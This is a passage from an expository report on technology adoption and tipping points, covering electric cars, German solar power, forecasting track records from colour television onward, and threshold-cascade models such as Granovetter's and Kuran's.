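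Sharpe and Lenton compared 18 European countries and found that electric cars' market share rose much more than proportionally with their cost advantage. Norway's share was over 50 percent, more than ten times that of almost any other country. They took this as evidence of a tipping point in consumer preferences. But the falling-cost model predicts the same pattern without any feedback if many buyers are nearly indifferent between electric and conventional cars.

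Norway's adoption curve also lacks an obvious break. The electric share of new cars took ten years to rise from 13 to 89 percent. From 2016 to 2021, the odds that a new car was electric grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 each year, close to the constant factor of a logistic curve. The share fell slightly in 2016, after tax cuts had made plug-in hybrids more attractive. A change in Norwegian tax policy could have interrupted the rise at almost any point, and Sharpe and Lenton themselves describe the country's tipping point as "not irreversible".

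Sharpe and Lenton expect a second, more lasting tipping point when electric cars, without tax breaks or subsidies, cost no more than petrol cars. Higher sales make batteries cheaper, which leads to more sales, so Norway's buyers help bring that point closer for everyone. They call this an upward-scaling cascade, in which one tipping point makes another more likely at a larger scale. Higher production does lower costs, but Norway buys only about 0.2 percent of the world's new cars, and China, the European Union and California matter far more.

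### Policy, firms and opposing feedback

*A socio-technical transition perspective on positive tipping points in climate change mitigation* (Geels and Ayoub, 2023) treats prices as only part of the explanation. It uses sales data, newspaper coverage and company reports to trace seven feedback loops between technology, firms, users, policymakers and the public. In 2008 and 2009, most carmakers expected electric cars to remain a small market. Many committed to the technology between 2015 and 2017, before sales took off. Batteries had become cheaper, Chinese demand was growing and governments were tightening their rules. Volkswagen also needed to repair its reputation after regulators caught it cheating on emissions tests.

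Geels and Ayoub conclude that policy support was essential. They also describe how carmakers lobbied to delay bans on petrol cars even while investing in electric models. In their other case, British offshore wind, energy companies lobbied for stronger climate policy because they stood to gain from it. This feedback from industry to policy can therefore speed up one technology and slow another, depending on who would lose money.

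The proposed dates for the electric car tipping points, around 2019 in Britain and 2020 worldwide, are less convincing. They are based on the total number of electric cars on the road. On a chart, a number that grows by the same percentage every year looks flat at first and then seems to bend upwards near the end. Extending the chart by five years moves the apparent bend.

Manjana Milkoreit raised a broader objection in a 2023 review. As Geels and Ayoub summarise it, she worried that scholars' wish to offer hope about the climate was affecting the quality of their research. Eker, Wilson and colleagues (2023) cite her work in *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* when they say that researchers overuse the term "tipping point". They sorted 36 papers and found that most presented their evidence as a narrative and focused on feedback that promotes change, leaving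 out feedback that opposes it. Sharpe and Lenton's account of electric cars was one of their examples of the narrative approach.

Supporters have accepted some of this criticism. Lenton and colleagues warn against wishful thinking and point out that some technologies, such as nuclear power, stagnated after growing quickly. They also accept that withdrawing important policy support can stop a transition that has already begun to propel itself. *Criticality and critical agency in societal tipping processes towards sustainability* (Smith, Folke and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Lenton and Milkoreit, says that many approaches to the subject assume too predictable a path. It proposes studying how susceptible a society is to tipping instead of looking for a single trigger.

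The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. Lenton and Milkoreit also co-wrote the paper by Abrams and colleagues, which reserves the term "tipping point" for changes with feedback, a threshold and persistence. Of these, only persistence is clear in the decline of British coal. A sharp response to price might count as a threshold, but the strict definition requires feedback to produce it.

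### German solar power

Solar power has one of the clearest feedback loops in energy. Sharpe and Lenton report that its cost falls by 28 percent each time the world's installed capacity doubles. This means that 1 percent more capacity lowers the cost by about 0.47 percent. If a 1 percent fall in cost raises sales by e percent, the gain of the loop is roughly

g = 0.47 · e

The gain reaches 1 when e is about 2.1, so growth feeds itself in this way only if a 1 percent fall in cost raises sales by at least 2.1 percent. For wind power, whose cost falls by 15 percent per doubling, e would have to be about 4.3. A steep fall in costs therefore does not establish a tipping point unless demand also responds strongly enough. That response can change over time, for instance when the electricity grid has no room for more solar panels.

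Germany helped start this loop. In 2000, when solar provided 0.01 percent of the country's electricity, it guaranteed owners of solar panels about €0.50 per kilowatt-hour they supplied. By 2022 solar's share was about 11 percent, and new solar plants were often cheaper than new coal plants. Mey and colleagues still judged that German solar had not yet passed a tipping point.

Mey and colleagues divided the power system into elements such as cost, market share, regulation, politics, public attitudes, infrastructure and suppliers, and coded whether each had tipped by 2000 and by 2022. Almost none had tipped by 2000. By 2022 technology and politics had moved strongly in solar's favour, but the grid had not kept up. Power lines took 10 to 15 years to plan, and operators sometimes had to turn off renewable generators because the lines could not carry their output. They expected solar to tip within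 the next decade.

Their standard is very demanding, because it requires every element to support the new technology. A system might have passed a point of no return years before its last power line was finished. The yes-or-no coding also depends on judgement. But the approach can identify obstacles that a price comparison would miss, such as the loss of government support. After Germany cut its support for solar, annual installations fell from more than 7 gigawatts in 2012 to less than 2 in 2014, and many German solar manufacturers failed.

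*Beyond Leaders and Laggards* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and colleagues, 2025) describes later work by Ayoub and Geels that found a similar pattern in Britain and Germany. Solar adoption slowed after it had apparently tipped, as governments changed policies and people argued about the cost. Global learning kept making panels cheaper, and German installations later grew well beyond their earlier peak. The cascade view explains much of the fall in cost, but outside pushes explain the timing of the German booms and slumps.

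Household solar also still depends on outside conditions. LCP Delta's *A difficult slowdown with reason for hope* (2025) attributes a European slowdown partly to lower subsidies. The consultancy expected home installations to fall from 3.2 million in 2023 to 2.5 million in 2024, with Germany among the countries hit hardest. The energy crisis was also fading and loans had become more expensive, so the decline does not show the effect of lower subsidies alone.

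### When support for electric cars ended

A study of 32 countries in *Nature Communications* claims that electric cars have passed a tipping point in Europe and China. According to newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026), the number of electric cars and plug-in hybrids doubled every 1.3 years in the European Union and every year in China. The researchers also found statistical warning signs in conventional cars' market share shortly before the pandemic. But the data end in 2023, just before several governments reduced support.

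Germany stopped its purchase subsidy in mid-December 2023. Registrations of battery cars fell 27 percent, from 524,000 that year to 381,000 in 2024. Some of this drop came from buyers bringing purchases forward. Companies lost the subsidy in September 2023 and rushed to register electric cars in August, when these made up almost a third of all registrations. Private buyers had almost no notice, so they had little chance to buy early. If 50,000 purchases moved from 2024 into 2023, the underlying fall was from 474,000 to 431,000, or 9 percent.

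Sales then recovered to 545,000 in 2025, or 19 percent of the market, without a national purchase subsidy. This suggests that the German market did not depend entirely on the subsidy. But stricter European emissions limits that year also gave carmakers good reason to sell more electric cars. Germany introduced a new subsidy for low- and middle-income households in 2026, so sales since then no longer show how the market does without one.

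The American tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric cars ended on September 30, 2025. Cox Automotive, a market research company, estimated that Americans bought 438,000 electric cars in the third quarter, a record, and 234,000 in the fourth. Sales for the two quarters combined were about 5 percent lower than in the same half of 2024, so at first most of the drop seemed to come from people buying early to get the credit. But newmobility.news reports that sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 28 percent lower than a year earlier. Over all three quarters, sales were down more than a tenth from a year earlier.

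Purchases brought forward therefore can't explain the whole decline. Congress had also removed the fines for carmakers that miss fuel-economy standards, so the credit may not be responsible for all of it either. The *Nature Communications* study does not claim that the United States had tipped, but it put the American doubling time at 1.7 years, not far from Europe's 1.3. This shows that fast growth does not reliably indicate whether a market can survive without support.

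China provides better evidence that sales growth can persist after support is reduced. It ended its national purchase subsidy at the end of 2022, but electric cars and plug-in hybrids still rose from just under 30 percent of car sales that year to almost half in 2024. Buyers still received a tax exemption and, later, trade-in payments. China also had many cheap models, and competition between manufacturers kept prices falling.

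Norway has reduced the tax advantages of electric cars step by step. In 2023 it began to charge value-added tax on the part of an electric car's price above 500,000 kroner, along with a new tax on weight. The electric share of new cars still rose from 79 to 82 percent. But the electric Golf in the earlier example would have been exempt from value-added tax because its price was below the limit. In January 2026 the government lowered the limit to 300,000 kroner. Total car sales that month fell by about three quarters from a year earlier because many people had bought in December, yet more than nine in ten new cars were electric.

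This is some evidence that Norwegians now prefer electric cars, but it is not a full test, because petrol cars are still heavily taxed. Mey and colleagues considered Norway close to tipping in 2023 and expected Germany to reach that point only after 2035. They noted that Norway had no car industry to oppose the change, whereas German carmakers had a lot of political influence.

Differences between buyers also matter, as the gradual view predicts. Almost three quarters of Norwegian owners of electric cars lived in single-family homes, where charging is easier, while more than half of Germans rent their homes. In Germany the average electric car still cost about €4,500 more than a petrol one in 2024. Tax policy explains why Norway moved far ahead of its neighbours, and the worldwide feedback between battery production and cost helps explain why others could follow. Even in Norway, the change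 on the road is gradual because people keep their cars for many years. In 2023 electric cars made up 82 percent of new sales there but only 24 percent of all cars on the road.

### The 5 percent claim

According to many articles, electric car sales start to grow much faster once they pass 5 percent of the market. The journalist Tom Randall popularised the figure in a Bloomberg analysis in July 2022, when the United States became the 19th country to pass it. He wrote that if the country followed the previous 18, electric cars could make up 25 percent of its new car sales by the end of 2025. Their share was about 8 percent for the whole year and 6 percent in the last three months.

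On an ordinary logistic curve, 5 percent can look like a tipping point. Whatever the growth rate, rising from 0.8 to 5 percent takes as long as rising from 5 to 25 percent. The first rise is barely visible on a chart and the second looks like a takeoff, although the process has not changed.

CleanTechnica's *From Niche To Normal* gives a wider range of 5 to 15 percent and supports it with examples such as smartphones, digital cameras and Norway's electric cars. All of these succeeded, so they cannot show how often a technology passes 5 percent and then stalls. The article also counts Germany as a success because its electric car share rose from about 3 percent in 2019 to over 13 percent in 2021, but the share was still between 13 and 14 percent in 2024.

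Other countries have stalled at lower levels. South Korea's electric share stayed between 9 and 10 percent from 2022 to 2024 before rising again. New Zealand's roughly halved in 2024, after the government ended its discount for buyers of clean cars. Countries that passed 5 percent have often reached much higher shares, but many of them were also subsidising electric cars, building chargers and tightening emissions rules. To test whether 5 percent matters in itself, researchers would have to compare countries just above and just below it that had similar policies and prices.

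## How well people have predicted the timing

Tom Randall's forecast for American electric cars gave a share and a date, so anyone could later see that it was wrong. Explanations written after a technology has spread can't be checked this way, so this section covers only forecasts made beforehand. A forecast can be right or wrong about whether people will adopt a technology, when its sales will take off, or how fast it will then spread.

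### Colour television

Manufacturers correctly predicted that Americans would buy colour television, but expected it to happen most of a decade too early. David Sarnoff, the chairman of the electronics company RCA, predicted that up to 1.5 million colour sets would be in use by the middle of 1956. Time's *Faded Rainbow* (1956) reported later that year that the number was no more than 75,000. The industry had expected people to buy sets once they were cheaper and more programmes were in colour. The cheapest sets did fall from $700 in 1955 to $500 or less, and the NBC network planned at least one colour programme a night. But the sets needed expert attention, and there were too few technicians to repair them. Reitan's *Early Color Television Receiver Production* puts the first significant sales more than ten years after the launch in 1954.

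Once sales had taken off, manufacturers expected the rapid growth to last longer than it did. They sold 2.7 million color sets in 1965 and 4.7 million in 1966. Ward's *The Color Television Industry* (1966) projected sales of 6.5 to 7 million for 1967, and manufacturers counted on more than 7 million. By the summer of 1967, according to Time's *Color TV* (1967), sales were only 8 percent ahead of the previous year, a pace of about 5.1 million a year, and 1.3 million sets were unsold.

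Frank Bass did better with his model of independent buyers and imitators. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, he forecast that sales of colour television sets would peak in 1968 at about 6.7 million. The paper came out in January 1969, but a working version had circulated since 1967. Mart (1968), a trade magazine, expected sales of 6 million in 1968, and *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) also gives 1968 as the peak. Bass therefore seems to have predicted the right year but overestimated peak sales by about a tenth.

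But his model covers only first purchases. Sales of all television sets rose by 25 percent in the first half of 1971 (U.S. Tariff Commission, *Television Receivers and Certain Parts Thereof*, 1971). Colour sales later climbed well above their 1968 level as families replaced old sets and bought second ones. A manufacturer deciding how many factories to keep also needed a forecast of that second rise.

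The eventual level of adoption was easier to predict. In the mid-1960s NBC predicted that colour television would reach 82 percent of homes by 1977, which was not far off, according to the Early Television Foundation's *NBC Hatches Rainbow of Color*.

### Forecasting from similar products

Forecasters have no sales figures to fit a curve to before a launch, but they can fit the Bass model to an earlier product and assume that the new one will follow the same pattern. Bass and his colleagues did this in 1992 for DIRECTV, a planned satellite television service. They surveyed potential customers about their intentions and asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. The managers chose cable. The paper reporting the results, *DIRECTV*, calls the forecast "quite good" when compared with actual subscriptions from 1994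 to 1999.

This was a forecast of a real launch, made two years ahead, but it is a single case with five yearly figures, and the forecasters judged its accuracy themselves. A forecast can also depend heavily on which earlier product it is based on. Kohli and colleagues estimated p, the rate of adoption without imitation, at 0.0057 for black-and-white television and 0.00011 for colour. They estimated q, the pull of existing users, at 0.148 for black-and-white and 0.64 for colour. After five years, a product on the black-and-white curve would have about 4 percent of its eventual buyers and one on the colour curve only 0.4 percent, so using one to forecast the other would have given a five-year figure wrong by a factor of ten.

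Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, tested the method on many products at once. They took American sales of consumer electronics and used 23 older products, with data only up to 1995, to forecast 21 newer ones, including digital cameras, smartphones and DVD players. This gave 210 yearly forecasts to check. For each product, they measured the error as

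error = average of |actual sales − forecast sales| / average actual sales

For a product that sells an average of a million units a year, a 50 percent error means that forecasts missed by half a million units in a typical year.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| One older product, chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar older product | 65% |
| The five most similar older products | 53% |
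| All 23 older products | 53% |
| The best single older product, identified afterwards | 30% |
| A Bass curve fitted to the actual sales | 14% |

Goodwin and colleagues compared products on 13 characteristics, such as portability and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy one. Forecasting from the most similar older product was not significantly better than forecasting from one picked at random. Averaging several older products helped, but most of the gain came from the first five or six. With all 23, the error ranged from 12 percent for cable receivers to 116 percent for personal video recorders.

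The method's true errors are probably larger, because Goodwin and colleagues took each product's total market from its actual sales, which nobody knows before a launch. Even so, an error of about 50 percent is close to what companies achieve. A study of 16 firms in the 1960s found an average error of 49 percent in forecasts for new consumer products.

The forecasts also tended to predict adoption that was too slow. The newer products had higher values of q than the older ones, and a formula based on the older products' characteristics underestimated the newer products' q by 0.26 on average. If p is 0.01, a product with a q of 0.66 reaches peak sales after a little over six years, but a forecaster who expected a q of 0.40 would predict nine. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, or that prices may have been falling faster.

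### Why the first half of a curve hides its ceiling

After a launch, forecasters can fit a curve to the product's own sales. Kohli and colleagues call the Bass model excellent at "backcasting" but unreliable for forecasting until several years of sales data are available. Early forecasts are unreliable because a product's growth at first barely depends on how many people will eventually buy it.

Suppose two technologies start at 1 percent of households and follow logistic curves with a growth rate of 0.5 a year. One will level off at 30 percent and the other at 90 percent. After three years they stand at 4.0 and 4.3 percent, a difference that most surveys would miss. After ten years they stand at 25 and 56 percent. The ceiling affects the curve only by slowing its growth, and growth slows little until a good part of the eventual buyers have bought.

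In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), Van den Bulte and Lilien noted that published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data, as if each product had been about to stop growing then. They fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later years one at a time. Each time the observed number of adopters rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent and q fell by about 10 percent.

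Simulations gave the same result even when the data came from the Bass model itself, so a wrong choice of formula does not explain it. A low ceiling with a high q fits the early figures almost as well as a high ceiling with a low q, and random errors in the data tend to push the estimate towards the low ceiling. In realistic conditions, the estimates of the ceiling and p could each be 20 percent too low and the estimate of q 30 percent too high. For a product with a p of 0.01 and a q of 0.4, errors of that size move the forecast peak from nine years after launch to just under eight and reduce the forecast total market by a fifth.

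When Van den Bulte and Lilien made the model more complicated by adding terms, its estimates for six innovations shifted more as new data arrived. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* also found that the bias reverses depending on whether the adoption curve leans towards early or late adopters. A forecaster who doesn't yet know the curve's shape therefore can't correct for the bias by simply adding a fifth to the estimated ceiling.

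### Predicting the takeoff

Bass suggested applying his model only once adoption reaches 1 to 3 percent of its peak, which excludes the earlier years, when investors most want a forecast. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied those years in *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997). They defined takeoff as the first year a product's sales growth crosses a threshold that depends on its existing sales, because a product that sells very little can double its sales without having taken off. Sales rose by more than 400 percent on average at takeoff.

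The lecture notes *Take-off Disruption* report that Golder and Tellis studied 31 categories of household products. For the 16 introduced after the Second World War, takeoff came on average six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63 percent of its original level and 1.7 percent of households had bought the product. Products introduced before the war had taken 18 years. Someone in 1950 who relied on the prewar record would therefore have predicted takeoff about 12 years too late.

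To predict takeoff, Golder and Tellis estimated the chance that a product that had not yet taken off would do so in a given year:

h(t) = h₀(t) · e^(β · z)

Here h₀(t) is the usual chance for a product of that age, z stands for the product's price, penetration and other characteristics, and β measures how strongly each affects the chance. If the usual chance in the fifth year is 20 percent and a price cut multiplies it by 1.5, the chance becomes 30 percent. Price and penetration were the strongest predictors. The expected error was 1.9 years for predictions made at launch and 1.2 years for those made one year ahead.

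That is a large improvement on the managers Golder and Tellis interviewed, many of whom did not know that successful products usually have a takeoff. But the error is still costly for anyone planning a factory. *Growing, growing, gone*, a later study of 30 product categories, found that sales grew by 45 percent a year for about eight years after takeoff. At that rate, predicting the takeoff 1.9 years too early or too late makes the sales forecast for any year of the growth period wrong by a factor of two.

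Price is also a less reliable signal than it appears from the averages. Many of the products took off when their prices fell below $1,000, $500 or $100, but colour televisions fell below $500 in 1956 and hardly sold. Golder and Tellis acknowledged that rising sales may also lead manufacturers to cut prices. Their averages also come from American households, and *Global Takeoff of New Products* found that the time to takeoff varied substantially across 31 countries, with Japan and Norway the fastest.

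Products that take longer to reach the market also tend to take longer to reach peak sales. Kohli and colleagues studied 32 household durables and found an average of 8.3 years between a product's last patent and its first substantial sales. The length of this wait had a correlation of 0.68 with the time from launch to peak sales. The dishwasher took 23 years to launch and another 49 to peak, while the trash compactor took one year to launch and three more to peak. A company knows the length of the wait at launch, and including it in forecasts significantly improved predictions early in a product's life.

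Growth after takeoff is also uneven. *Growing, growing, gone* found that sales typically fell by 15 percent when about a third of the population owned the product, and stayed below their previous peak for five years. That third was roughly half of the share that eventually owned it. A forecaster who fits a single-peaked curve at that point may mistake the drop in sales for a sign that the market is nearly full.

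### People against formulas

Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva report in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (2014) that managers' judgement is the most common way of forecasting a new product. They found no research that had directly tested how well managers predict year-by-year adoption before a launch, but they had reasons to expect poor results. In experiments, people have trouble extending even straight trends and do badly with exponential growth. Managers who compete for a budget may exaggerate a product's prospects, and those who helped develop it may believe their own exaggerations. Many potential customers will decide only after hearing from other buyers, so they can't say reliably in a survey what they will do in three years.

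The managers that Golder and Tellis interviewed tended to forecast growth in a straight line. A manager might correctly expect a product to sell 100,000 units in its tenth year and draw a straight line from zero, which puts third-year sales at 30,000. If sales don't take off until the sixth year, they may be only 2,000 in the third, and the company may cancel the product even though its long-run forecast was right.

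Straight lines work better for technologies already in decline. In *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (2018), MacRae tested four growth formulas, including the logistic and Bass models, on 25 such technologies. He also asked 250 British managers with forecasting experience to predict 12 of them. The logistic and Bass models were the most accurate formulas, but the pooled forecasts of managers who saw the past figures in a table beat all four. Managers who saw the same figures as a graph did worse. Over short periods, a straight line through the last three observations matched or beat all of these methods.

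These results are consistent with the doubts about managers' judgement before a launch. MacRae's managers had past figures to work from and no stake in the outcome, and averaging many people's answers cancels some of their individual errors. The declines had also already begun, so neither the managers nor the formulas had to predict when a technology would start to lose users.

### Forecasts of sudden change

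Clayton Christensen, who developed the theory of disruptive innovation, made one of the most specific forecasts of sudden change. In *Disrupting Class* (2008), he, Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson predicted that American high schools would deliver about half of their courses online by 2019. About 1 percent of courses were online then, and the number was growing quickly. They extended that growth along a logistic curve. For the share to rise from 1 to 50 percent in 12 years, the odds that a course was online had to multiply by about 1.5 every year.

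Christensen and his co-authors expected online courses to overtake classroom teaching in American high schools by 2019 because they would be cheaper and easier to adapt to each student. That year, schools still taught the great majority of their courses in classrooms. The pandemic moved most courses online within weeks in 2020, and they returned to classrooms once it allowed. A forecast of 2020 would have seemed correct, even though the reasoning behind it had nothing to do with an epidemic. The forecast also relied on weak early data. When a technology has 1 percent of the market, the data contain almost no information about where it will level off, and many schools used online courses to offer subjects they otherwise couldn't, rather than to replace their teachers.

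RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, made a still bolder prediction in 2017. It expected fleets of self-driving electric cars to provide 95 percent of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulators approving such vehicles. That deadline has not passed, and by late 2026 driverless taxis carried paying passengers in several American cities, but people still travelled almost all their miles in cars with human drivers. Even if driverless fleets already provided 0.1 percent of the miles, the odds that a given mile was driverless would have to grow nearly twelvefold every year to reach 95 percent by the end of 2030. The odds that a new car in Norway was electric less than doubled each year from 2016 to 2021.

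Judged by its calendar deadline, this forecast will almost certainly fail. But a defender could argue that, as worded, the ten years begin only when regulators approve driverless cars throughout the country, so the deadline keeps moving back until they do. A conditional forecast like this tests how well people predict timing only if it also specifies a date for the condition.

Official forecasts for solar power erred in the other direction and were too low. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar power in 2030, but the world passed that level in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12 percent a year from the 23 gigawatts then installed, and actual growth was about 40 percent. For years afterwards, the agency's main scenarios showed yearly installations staying roughly level, while actual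 installations kept rising.

The agency replies that these scenarios show what would follow from governments' existing policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair description of the method, and part of the gap came from policies that governments adopted later. But a model that gives too little weight to the feedback between solar power's growth and its falling cost will produce figures that are too low year after year. Repeated misses in the same direction are more serious than a single miss, which can be bad luck, because they mean the method isn't being corrected.

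### Early and late errors

The direction of the error seems to depend on who makes the forecast and at what stage. Before takeoff, people who sell or champion a technology tend to expect it too soon, as Sarnoff did with colour television and Christensen with online courses. When adoption is speeding up, forecasts based on older products or existing policies tend to underestimate its speed, as happened with solar power and the electronics Goodwin and colleagues studied. Curves fitted to a product's early sales tend to level off too soon and too low. The same forecaster can therefore expect takeoff too early and underestimate the growth that follows.

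The evidence for this pattern is thin, because nobody keeps a full record of forecasts. If 40 analysts spread their guesses evenly over 20 years, two of them will name the right year by luck, and journalists will later interview those two. Sarnoff's missed prediction and the agency's solar projections are famous because they were so far off, while a forecast that missed by 20 percent is rarely mentioned again. Famous cases therefore make forecasters look both more foresighted and more foolish than they are. The 21 electronics products are a better guide to the typical error, because Goodwin and colleagues did not choose them by how accurately anyone had predicted them.

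Even systematic studies are little help in predicting whether people will adopt a technology at all. Kohli and colleagues included only successful products, partly because data on failures are hard to find. The average of six years to takeoff likewise covers only products that took off. An investor who applies that average to a new gadget assumes the gadget will succeed, which may be the most doubtful part of the forecast.

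Collecting every forecast about one kind of product, whether or not it succeeded, avoids much of this bias. Klopfenstein (1989), in *Forecasting consumer adoption of information technology and services*, did this for home video, gathering studies from the late 1960s to the early 1980s and checking which of their assumptions had been right. The studies covered both videocassette recorders, which eventually reached most American homes, and videodisc players, which RCA backed but stopped making in 1984.

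## Why the timing of a cascade is hard to foresee

Forecasters may get a date wrong because their method is poor, as the repeated underestimates of solar power suggest, or because nobody could have predicted it. According to cascade theory, no method could remove every error, because when a group is close to its critical mass, the outcome can depend on a few people whom a forecaster has no reason to notice.

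### Different crowds from the same city

Granovetter's crowd with one person at every threshold from 0 to 99 always ends with all 100 people rioting. Granovetter also imagined a city with the same even spread, where 1 percent of residents have each threshold, and let crowds of 100 form in it at random. A crowd can't riot unless it includes someone with a threshold of 0. The chance that it includes nobody like that is

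0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

In about another 14 percent of crowds, exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. About half of all crowds therefore produce one rioter or none. The chance that everyone in a crowd of n people joins in is (1 + 1/n)^n / (n + 1), or less than 3 percent when n is 100.

Granovetter thought this might explain why the same family planning programme succeeds in one area and fails in another where people want nearly the same things. Someone comparing the two areas would look for a difference in the programme or in local attitudes, but there might not be one.

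An even spread of thresholds is an extreme case because each new rioter brings in one more on average, no matter how many have already joined. If 5 percent of the city's residents had a threshold of 0, only 0.6 percent of crowds would have nobody willing to start a riot. Random differences between groups matter most near a critical point, and a forecaster usually doesn't know how close a group is to that point.

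### When randomness makes outcomes more predictable

Granovetter's rioters always join as soon as enough others have, and never before. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes act out of character. In their simulations, someone with a threshold of T percent takes part with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2 · (T − L)))

when L percent of the group are already taking part. If 20 percent have joined, a person with a threshold of 30 has a 12 percent chance of joining anyway, and a person with a threshold of 10 has a 12 percent chance of staying out.

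Macy and Evtushenko simulated crowds of 100 people, drawing their thresholds from a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the point at which Granovetter's jump occurs. When people followed their thresholds strictly, nearly everyone ended up taking part in a quarter of the crowds, and the cascade failed in the rest. With a little randomness, every crowd reached nearly full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone would join before their threshold was met and prompt others to join when the cascade would otherwise have stopped.

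This is partly because random behaviour has much the same effect as a wider spread of thresholds. The randomness in this formula raises the effective standard deviation from 12.2 to about 15, well past the point where the jump occurs. With this randomness, a group would be at the critical point if its thresholds had a standard deviation of about 8. Macy and Evtushenko did find a second set of groups in which randomness made the outcome harder to predict. These groups had too few people with low thresholds to take off without randomness, but with it some took off by chance.

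Randomness also helped much less in small groups. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before, while groups of 1,000 reached full participation within ten rounds. An industry with ten large firms may therefore be harder to forecast than a market of a million households, where individual quirks average out, but only if they are independent. A recession can break that independence by making households postpone a purchase at the same time.

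### Hidden preferences

A forecaster needs to know people's thresholds to tell how close a group is to its critical mass, but the economist Timur Kuran argued that people may hide the opinions that determine those thresholds. Kuran was trying to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise, and published his theory in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) a few months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell.

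In Kuran's model, people who dislike their government pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak, because they fear punishment. But pretending is unpleasant, especially for those who dislike the government most. Each person changes sides once the opposition has enough support to make honesty the better choice, so a small event can set off a cascade.

Kuran proposed a measure of how vulnerable a government is:

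revolutionary potential = size of the possible shift − size of the push needed to start it

Support for the opposition is measured as a share of the population, weighted by people's influence. In one of Kuran's example countries, a push that raised expected support above 50 percent would carry it to 80 percent, so the potential for revolution, which is the size of that jump, is 0.3. In another, a push above 20 percent would carry it to 100 percent, so the potential is 0.8. In a third, no push can start a revolution, so the potential is zero. But as Slee objected, an observer could not tell the three countries apart, because everyone in them publicly supports the government at the start.

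In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled the country 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. Such a revolution looks inevitable afterwards because people speak openly about their grievances, and some exaggerate how early they turned against the government. Historians can then draw on these many accounts to explain the revolution in a way nobody could have done beforehand.

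Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991) and predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. This prediction is hard to test, because any surprising revolution seems to confirm it. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp criticised a similar account of the East German protests for relying on a formal model instead of survey data. Surveys from 1990 suggest that protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. Some may therefore have joined out of optimism, before the protests were large enough to be safe. But they answered after the protests had succeeded, and may have remembered being more hopeful than they were.

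The theory applies to some technologies inside organisations. Employees may praise a system that their chief executive has championed while keeping their own spreadsheets. If a new chief executive criticises the system, they may all abandon it within weeks. But employees face milder punishments than dissidents, and an employer can ask for their opinions anonymously. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, a simple poll freed five of six stuck groups. People also have little reason to hide what they think about many technologies. Kuran's argument is most relevant when managers impose a technology or when staff fear that it will cost them their jobs.

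### The same songs in eight markets

Even someone who knew everyone's preferences might not be able to predict the outcome. Testing this means letting the same situation play out several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did so in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, with 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

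Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", each starting with no downloads and showing only its own counts. The songs were the same in every world and the participants were similar, so a song's success could differ between worlds only because of chance and the influence of earlier choices.

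In all eight worlds, the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose without seeing the counts. A song's share also varied more from world to world than between groups choosing independently. In a second experiment, Salganik and colleagues listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more influential, and both effects grew. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later cited "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who chose independently, first in one world and 40th in another.

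Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this uncertainty. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. A large enough difference in quality therefore makes the outcome easier to predict, even when people influence each other.

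These experiments tested which song would win, not when people would start downloading music. They support Arthur's claim that the winner among competing technologies can depend on small early events. Someone in the 1970s could have been confident that households would buy video recorders without knowing whether VHS or Betamax would prevail. The music experiments don't show whether the date of a takeoff is easier or harder to predict than the winner.

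### Early warning signals

Some researchers hope to detect an approaching tipping point without knowing anyone's threshold, by watching how a system responds to small disturbances. Suppose the share of people taking part in something is x percentage points above or below its usual level. If people can leave as well as join, then in the next round

x(t + 1) = g · x(t) + new random shocks

where g is the feedback gain near that level. As g approaches 1, the system recovers more slowly, because a fraction g of each disturbance is left after every round. Its variance also increases, since old disturbances add to new ones:

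variance of x = variance of the shocks / (1 − g²)

The third signal is rising autocorrelation, which means each observation becomes more like the one before. In this model, the correlation between one round and the next equals g.

The table applies these formulas to Granovetter's bell-curve crowd with a mean threshold of 25, starting from its low resting point.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Feedback gain | Share of a disturbance left after five rounds | Variance as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
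|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | less than 0.1% | 1.05 |
| 11 | 0.39 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 19% | 2.1 |
| 12.2 | about 1 | nearly all | extremely large |

Most of the warning comes just before the jump. At a standard deviation of 12, the variance is only twice what it was at 10. If a forecaster compared ten yearly figures from each period, an ordinary statistical test would not detect a difference until the variance had more than tripled. A forecaster with daily figures from a website would have a much better chance of noticing the change in time than one with a single sales figure a year for an industry.

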